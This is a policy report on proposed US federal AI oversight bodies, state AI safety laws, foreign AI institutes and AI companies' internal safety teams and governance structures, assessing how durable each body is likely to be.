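The most modest plan would put CAISI into law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

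Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would authorise the higher figure of $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's current funding, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would still write voluntary guidelines and evaluate models. Other parts of the draft would place binding duties on developers that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

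Two software trade groups backed the draft. Unions and consumer groups objected because it would block some state laws for three years. The head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said she would welcome serious federal regulation but not in exchange for blocking those laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

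In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, who would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

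This is a strong power to give to an official whom the president can dismiss at any time. A secretary who shared Lutnick's view of regulation might never use it. Passing the FRONTIER Act would therefore change what the government is legally allowed to do about a dangerous model much more than what this administration is likely to do.

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she published a summary of the new version, in which federal rules would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy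 Roundup* (2026).

On the same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Like the rewritten FRONTIER Act, it includes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight" but names no agency to carry it out. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

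Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposes a new regulator, the National AI Charter Authority, which would work somewhat like the regulator of national banks. AI companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from the authority, and larger ones would need approval from Congress. Companies would renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

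Charter fees would fund the authority, giving it some protection from a hostile Congress. Deadlock in Congress normally protects companies from new rules, but under this plan it could leave a large developer without the right to operate. Developers would fight that provision harder than any audit requirement. The plan also doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell which firms would need a charter.

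Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use deadlock in a similar way. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, so companies that wanted to resume work would have to campaign for a regulator. British embryo researchers also accepted licensing so that they could continue their work, but in their case Parliament had come close to passing a ban.

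| Plan | Who would do the overseeing | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | CAISI, by statute | Tests and voluntary guidelines | House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, by statute, with duties for large developers | Tests, voluntary guidelines, incident reports | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary and independent auditors | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Introduced in July, rewrite unfinished |
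| SAFE AI Act | Not yet specified | Penalties and emergency orders | Outline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Development paused until the agency exists | Introduced in September |
| National AI Charter Act | New National AI Charter Authority | Charters, approval before release, shutdowns | Framework |

Congress has adopted none of these plans, and the Associated Press found no clear agreement in early December on which ideas should go into a final law. Sponsors of the pending bills will probably have to reintroduce them in January.

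Putting CAISI into statute would help it last. In Lewis's model, an ordinary executive-created agency has a 49 per cent chance of surviving ten years, and a statute raises that to about 63 per cent. But a statute alone would not have stopped most of what happened to the centre in 2026. The administration could still have fired the director, moved officials to the White House and stopped publishing evaluations. To prevent that, Congress would have to write specific duties into the law, such as a deadline for publishing each evaluation, so that someone could ask a court to enforce them.

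### The votes after the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three House seats unassigned in the count. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate.

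The two-thirds needed to override a veto means 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to override | 290 | 67 |
| Democrats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Republicans needed | About 31 | 11 |
| Share of that chamber's Republicans | About 18% | 25% |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes yes. If one in twenty votes no, the number of Republicans needed rises to 44 in the House and 14 in the Senate. Absences can lower the number needed. If 15 House Republicans stay away, 420 members vote, the threshold falls to 280 and 21 Republicans are enough. A Republican who dislikes the veto but does not want to be seen opposing the president can therefore help override it by missing the vote.

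The Senate is the harder chamber to get a regulator through. In Krehbiel's terms, if Democrats stay united and the president is prepared to sign, the fourth most willing Republican senator decides how strong a regulator can be. If the president threatens a veto, the eleventh most willing decides. Republicans defied the White House on AI in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But that vote kept a new federal restriction out of a bill, which is much easier than creating a regulator against a president's will. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, a milder plan than most, had only three named House Republican backers, including Obernolte.

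### Ways to avoid an override

Supporters of an AI body could add it to a bill that the president is reluctant to veto, such as the defence policy act that Congress passes every year. Members of both parties are already trying to use the current one to limit chip exports, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support this. The defence act for 2021 created the federal office that coordinates AI policy. Trump vetoed that act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Few members would have voted to override a veto of the AI office alone.

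Congress can more easily use a defence act to create a small office than a licensing authority. Anyone with a strong objection can threaten to hold up the whole act, so its managers tend to leave out provisions that divide the parties. Congress must also pass spending bills each year, and these could raise CAISI's budget without a separate statute, though only for a year at a time.

The other route is a bargain over state laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many of them, and Trump might accept a stronger federal body in return. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to fit their proposals to the March plan, but could then struggle to satisfy their own voters. Trahan's rewrite makes the bargain harder because it drops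 most of what the White House wanted.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a chance to pass light regulation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it, to avoid both endorsing a popular measure and losing an override vote.

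A law that gives CAISI a statutory basis, more money and a duty to receive incident reports seems the most likely result of these routes. The House committee vote shows that Republicans will support the statutory basis, OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more resources, and the president's order uses its tests. A new agency with the power to block a release has none of these advantages.

### Which committee would handle it

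Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should write the law. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not given his view.

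Divided committee jurisdiction could make an AI regulator harder to adopt. A broad AI bill could be referred to the committees on science, commerce, the judiciary and homeland security, and a chair who dislikes it can delay it. If three committees each had an independent 70 per cent chance of approving their part, the bill would have about a 34 per cent chance of clearing all three. A single committee with the power to write legislation would remove some of these hurdles and could later protect the regulator. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy protected the Atomic Energy Commission in this way for almost three decades, though critics thought it protected the commission too well.

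House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Any group of members can form a caucus, and this one will have no power over companies or bills. It may still help to find the 31 Republicans.

### Arguments for and against a new regulator

Jacobs's basic case for regulation is that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said the public already sets conditions for anyone who wants to run a bank, sell medicines or operate a reactor, "and AI companies should be no different," according to Broadband Breakfast.

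Supporters also argue that voluntary checks get weaker as the technology gets stronger. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators see or stop using them, and CAISI depends on the same kind of consent.

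Opponents' main concern is competition with China. Trump argues that strict oversight could make the United States lose its lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high." This is a serious objection to licensing, since a regulator that takes six months to approve each model would delay American companies but not Chinese ones. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports or audits, which need not delay a release.

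The industry's published arguments often concern whether to override state AI laws, not whether to create a federal regulator. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI spreads. Even if it is right, it measures the benefit of having one set of rules, which is no reason to prefer national rules without a regulator to national rules with a good one.

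A government tester may also no longer have a clear job. Logan Koepke, of the technology non-profit Upturn, asked what government testing would add if the largest companies are being encouraged to run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. One possible answer is that a government body could see classified information about threats and compare results across companies. It could also publish findings that a company would rather keep private, but only if its leaders were free to do so, and CAISSI's leaders don't currently seem to be.

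The Hugging Face break-in helps show which powers would matter. It happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so a regulator that only approved models for public release would have had no authority over it. Mandatory incident reporting would have brought the government in early, but only once someone had noticed the attack. The FRONTIER Act's power to restrict development and internal use would have applied directly if the commerce secretary had judged the risk catastrophic, but an attack on one company's servers probably would not have met that standard.

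## AI bodies in US states and other countries

Congress has not created an AI regulator, but several states and foreign governments have passed AI laws. California legislators have twice proposed a state board for AI safety. Neither board was created, though many of the duties proposed with them later became law.

### California

The California legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. Wiener first proposed a new division of the state's technology department to administer the law. By the final vote, legislators had replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the rules on which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected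 that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which does not create a board. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The only organisation the law creates is a consortium that plans public computing facilities and has no oversight role. An early version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators dropped that requirement, and a similar one from a law on companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

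The next attempt, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. California legislators often reuse bills for unrelated subjects. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* show how much the AI plan changed.

| Version | Who would approve outside testers | What a developer would gain from using one |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Attorney general | A defence against injury lawsuits |
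| Next version | Attorney general | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care |
| Mid-2026 version | New state commission | No legal protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit that counts as evidence but does not settle a case |

By July 2026 the plan was for a seven-member commission, with the governor appointing five members to four-year terms. It would have belonged to a new consumer agency under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also feared that the commission would in effect write regulations without the usual public procedure. The committee's analysis suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft its standards.

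Legislators removed the commission from SB 813 in the last weeks of the session. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists only one change to the text, the removal of a clause that made the bill depend on another bill. By 30 August, when the Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, legislators had given the commission's remaining tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and no senator voted against the final one. The weaker plan had fewer opponents, though the Hugging Face break-in in July may also have won it some votes.

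The agency now has until 1 January 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* provides no money for the work and drops an earlier plan to charge auditors fees. GovBuddy's summary on the same page still describes the commission, which does not exist, so a count of new bodies based on bill summaries would wrongly include it.

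Auditors can charge the companies they examine, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but that condition may not make them independent enough. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A tester that needs that much help from each company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

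A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2029 before passing the bill, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell audits that check compliance with state AI law. Their fees will go into a special fund, but the legislature must vote to release the money. Legislators also weakened a rule on conflicts of interest. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

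As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system, so the register could open with little work for the people on it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's officials will write most of the criteria, and they could legally give this unfunded task very little attention.

### New York

In New York, late negotiations over the RAISE Act added a new state office. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have answered to the attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 created an office in the Department of Financial Services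 to receive developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A $3 million fine would matter little to a company with $10 billion in revenue. The law will probably have most of its effect through the information that developers have to publish or hand over.

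The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), can write rules. Large frontier developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. They must also send it summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, currently every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT should learn something from these summaries about internal work like the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

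Large developers appear to pay for DIGIT through a levy divided among them. The only source for this is a copy of the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but the department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision in a similar way. The levy would not burden developers much. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so if DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill evenly, each would pay $2 million, or less than 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

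DIGIT is established by statute and may have its own source of money, but it has little protection from the governor. It has no board or fixed terms, and its head reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates. A governor who disliked DIGIT's work could replace the superintendent without changing the law.

New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. This is more than five times what the federal testing centre gets in a year, although New York's money may have to last much longer than a year.

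### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois created no new body. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, but it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The law takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the audit reports, and the public gets a summary. The bill already included the audit requirement when OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

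Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, have objected that AI auditing hardly exists as a profession and has no agreed standards. They are largely right, but companies have had little reason to pay for audits that no law requires. Illinois will now create some demand by requiring audits, though it has no system for approving auditors. California is building such a system but doesn't require audits. Its criteria are due just as the Illinois audits begin, so Illinois auditors may rely on them.

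Colorado's law changed the most after adoption. The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The attorney general, rather than a new agency, was to enforce it from February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal Justice Department joined on its side. In May, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that mainly imposes duties to notify people (headline in Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

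The postponement probably made the law easier to replace, because it gave Colorado companies a reason to delay the kind of investment that, according to Patashnik, makes reforms last. Also, no agency had staff whose jobs depended on the law.

| State law | Who does the overseeing | Who pays | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Existing state offices | State budget | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency, which approves auditors | No new money | Criteria due by January 2028 |
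| California AB 1405 | The same agency, which registers auditors | Auditors' fees | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT and the attorney general | Apparently large developers | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditors and existing state offices | Developers pay for audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Colorado's replacement law | Attorney general | State budget | January 2027 |

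### The threat of preemption

Even a state office that survives every local election can lose its purpose if Congress overrides the law it enforces. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. Tech Times reports that supporters then tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence act.

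In December 2025, President Trump turned to executive action. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. The threat did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. It may have had more effect in states that depend more on the money.

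An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to agree that the law is invalid. One common argument is that a state must not burden business in the rest of the country. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. Free speech may be a better argument against laws that make developers publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its safety plan is like those reports, but a state would reply that the plan contains facts about a dangerous product, which governments have more freedom to demand.

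The broadest recent proposal in Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Representative Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DIGIT would then remain in the department but lose most of its work. The states could enforce their laws again after three years, but experienced staff might have left by then.

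Companies reasonably complain that state rules are inconsistent. New York requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. A company can satisfy both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. Conflicting definitions or audit methods would cost companies more, and the number of possible conflicts grows with each state that passes a law.

Preemption became less likely in November, when Democrats won Congress. They also raised their number of governors to 30 and took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. The November plans from Trahan and Jacobs would leave stricter state laws in force. But a compromise with the president could still include a broad override, and the risk returns with every new Congress. With an assumed 15 per cent chance of an override in each two-year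 Congress, state frontier laws would have only a 44 per cent chance of lasting through the next five. Even a low risk in each Congress could therefore matter more than anything the states do.

### Britain

The British institute is the best example so far of an AI body without a statute that has survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

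Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept the institute. The party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers talked about giving the institute a legal basis and more independence. By late 2026 they had not introduced a bill to do either. Ministers worried that regulating before the United States did would drive investment away, and wanted good relations with Trump's administration.

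In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This changed its work only slightly, because it had mainly tested for dangerous capabilities from the start. Its funding also continued, at about £66 million a year, and it has had more than 100 technical staff.

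Britain's AI institute has outlasted at least two changes of technology secretary, one of which came with a new governing party, although British executive agencies tend to be at greater risk under new ministers. The institute was well known abroad when Labour took office, and closing it would have saved little money. Security officials also found its work useful.

But the institute has also been easy to keep because it cannot block anything a company does. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Its independence will be harder to maintain if it finds a serious danger in a model from a company that ministers are asking to build data centres in Britain. A statute could let it demand access and publish its findings, but those powers would give companies more reason to oppose it.

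### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the European Parliament had approved the AI Act. The office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The act gives the office tasks but defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could rename or break up the office but would still have to do the work. Removing that duty would require a new law, proposed by the Commission and approved by both the Parliament and a large majority of member states.

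The office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, about 100 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The EU budget pays for the office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025.

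A different part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls medical devices. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but many countries were late in choosing them, and technical standards were late too. In July 2026 an amending law, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

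The amending law kept the bodies and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. But it delayed the high-risk duties, so a national authority that hired people to enforce them now has to explain to its finance ministry why it needs those staff before the duties apply.

Supporters of the delay argue, fairly, that enforcing rules without standards would only have punished companies for guessing wrong. Colorado also began with a postponement, but the EU set new dates in law and already has an office enforcing another part of the act. If the EU postpones the high-risk duties again in 2027, it will be much harder to believe that they will ever apply in full.

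The AI Office has also been through some political turnover. The June 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, and a new commissioner for technology took over that December. But Ursula von der Leyen remained the Commission's president, so the office has so far worked only under a president who helped create it.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada created an AI institute, but its separate attempt to pass an AI law failed. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a large privacy bill. The act would have let the industry minister appoint an AI and Data Commissioner from the ministry's own staff. Critics said that a ministry that promotes the AI industry should not also police it, and that the bill left nearly every important definition to later regulations. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended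 Parliament in January 2025, which ended all pending government bills.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute had opened two months earlier with C$50 million over five years. It needed no separate law, so the suspension did not affect it. It also survived Trudeau's replacement by Mark Carney, who belongs to the same party but emphasized using AI more than regulating it. At C$10 million a year, the institute costs too little to be an obvious target for cuts. Its funding runs out around 2029, when the government will have to decide whether to renew it.

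South Korea adopted a statute under much worse political conditions. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Opposition parties controlled the assembly, but both main parties wanted the law, partly because it supports the AI industry as well as regulating it. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition won the presidency in June 2025, and the act took effect on schedule in January 2026.

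South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened inside a government research institute a month before the vote. The act then gave it a legal basis by allowing, but not requiring, the science minister to run such an institute. The maximum fine under the act is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A broad coalition and low costs for companies probably explain much of the law's easy passage. It is less clear whether the same coalition would hold if the government began to fine large Korean companies heavily.

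### What their survival is worth as evidence

| Body | Legal basis | Turnover faced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's two proposed boards | Bills only | None | Never adopted |
| New York's DIGIT | Statute | None yet | Registering developers; law starts in January |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | New governing party and ministers | Survives, with a new name and narrower purpose |
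| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers in the AI Act | New Parliament and commissioner | Survives, with more powers |
| Canada's AI and Data Commissioner | Bill only | Prime minister announced his resignation | Never adopted |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government decision | New prime minister from the same party | Survives |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, then statute | New president from another party | Survives |

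In this group, governments set up testing institutes more easily than regulators that needed a new law. Two of the four surviving bodies, one with a statute and one without, have lasted through a change of governing party. Two cases are too few to show whether a statute helps a body last.

Most of these bodies are under four years old, so their survival so far is weak evidence of how long they will last. The British, EU, Canadian and South Korean bodies have existed for a combined total of about ten years. If each body had a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none would have ended by now. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would still be 35 per cent. Even at 25 per cent a year, a rate at which few bodies would last a decade, it would be about one in 18.

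## Safety boards and teams inside AI companies

AI companies have set up many kinds of internal safety body, and some are much easier to abolish than others. A manager can close a team by giving its members other work, and a chief executive can dissolve an advisory board by announcing it. Directors must vote to end a board committee. A few bodies are protected by a charter that shareholders would have to amend, or by an agreement with a public authority. Closing these requires more people's consent, though they can lose their influence well before they close.

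### Teams and councils that executives can close

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. The council had no power over products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met, so nobody knows whether the company would have followed its advice.

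Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. The board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and in 2019 the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's influence over those four years had depended on Smith's willingness to listen to it.

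Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. In a recording Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. In November 2023 Meta split up its roughly four-year-old Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that built generative AI products.

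OpenAI has closed several safety teams. In July 2023 it gave a superalignment team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. People familiar with its work told reporters that it never received the promised computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had a lot more to do, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Another team, which advised on readiness for highly capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its head left. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026.

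### Whether the work continues

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all defended such closures by saying, roughly, that the work continues and that safety staff now sit closer to the people who build the products. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. By the company's own count, the number of people working on responsible AI rose from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023.

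This explanation may well be true in some cases. A separate team often learns about a product when it is nearly finished, while an engineer in the product group can change it early. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on ethics in technology companies. It found that these workers had little formal authority and had to persuade product teams one at a time. Frequent reorganisations made this harder by breaking up the relationships they relied on.

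Headcount is a poor measure of whether safety work has shrunk after a company merges its safety team into other teams. If a company replaces 30 full-time specialists with 60 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety, the number of people doubles, but the amount of work falls from 30 full-time jobs to 12. Better evidence would include the hours spent on safety before and after the merger, the computing power available for it, and the number of releases that safety staff delayed. It also matters who decides the engineers' pay and promotion, because an engineer whose manager earns a bonus for releasing a model on time may be slow to object to the release.

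### Bodies that answer to directors

Until 2025 the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and they had no duty to increase its profits. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, and that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. The board reinstated him after five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, left the board.

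OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff, whose equity would have lost much of its value if the company fell apart. The directors also gave employees little explanation for the dismissal, which made it easy for Altman's supporters to organise.

In May 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's superalignment team closed, the company's board created a Safety and Security Committee that at first included the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September it became a committee of independent directors with the power to delay a model's release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often it objects,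 if it does at all.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. According to TIME, when investors and clients asked during the OpenAI crisis whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic had divided power differently, through a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had been Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors.

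According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which the company added to its charter. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. When one leaves, the others choose a successor in consultation with Anthropic.

The original terms also let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, but did not publish how large the supermajority had to be. An online essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the unpublished agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended it. Citing OpenAI's crisis, it also warned that the people who control a company on paper may not control it in practice.

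Anthropic changed the structure before it sold shares to the public. In September 2026 it asked shareholders to give the founders joint voting control over most corporate matters, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, the founders hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and the trust holds one share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

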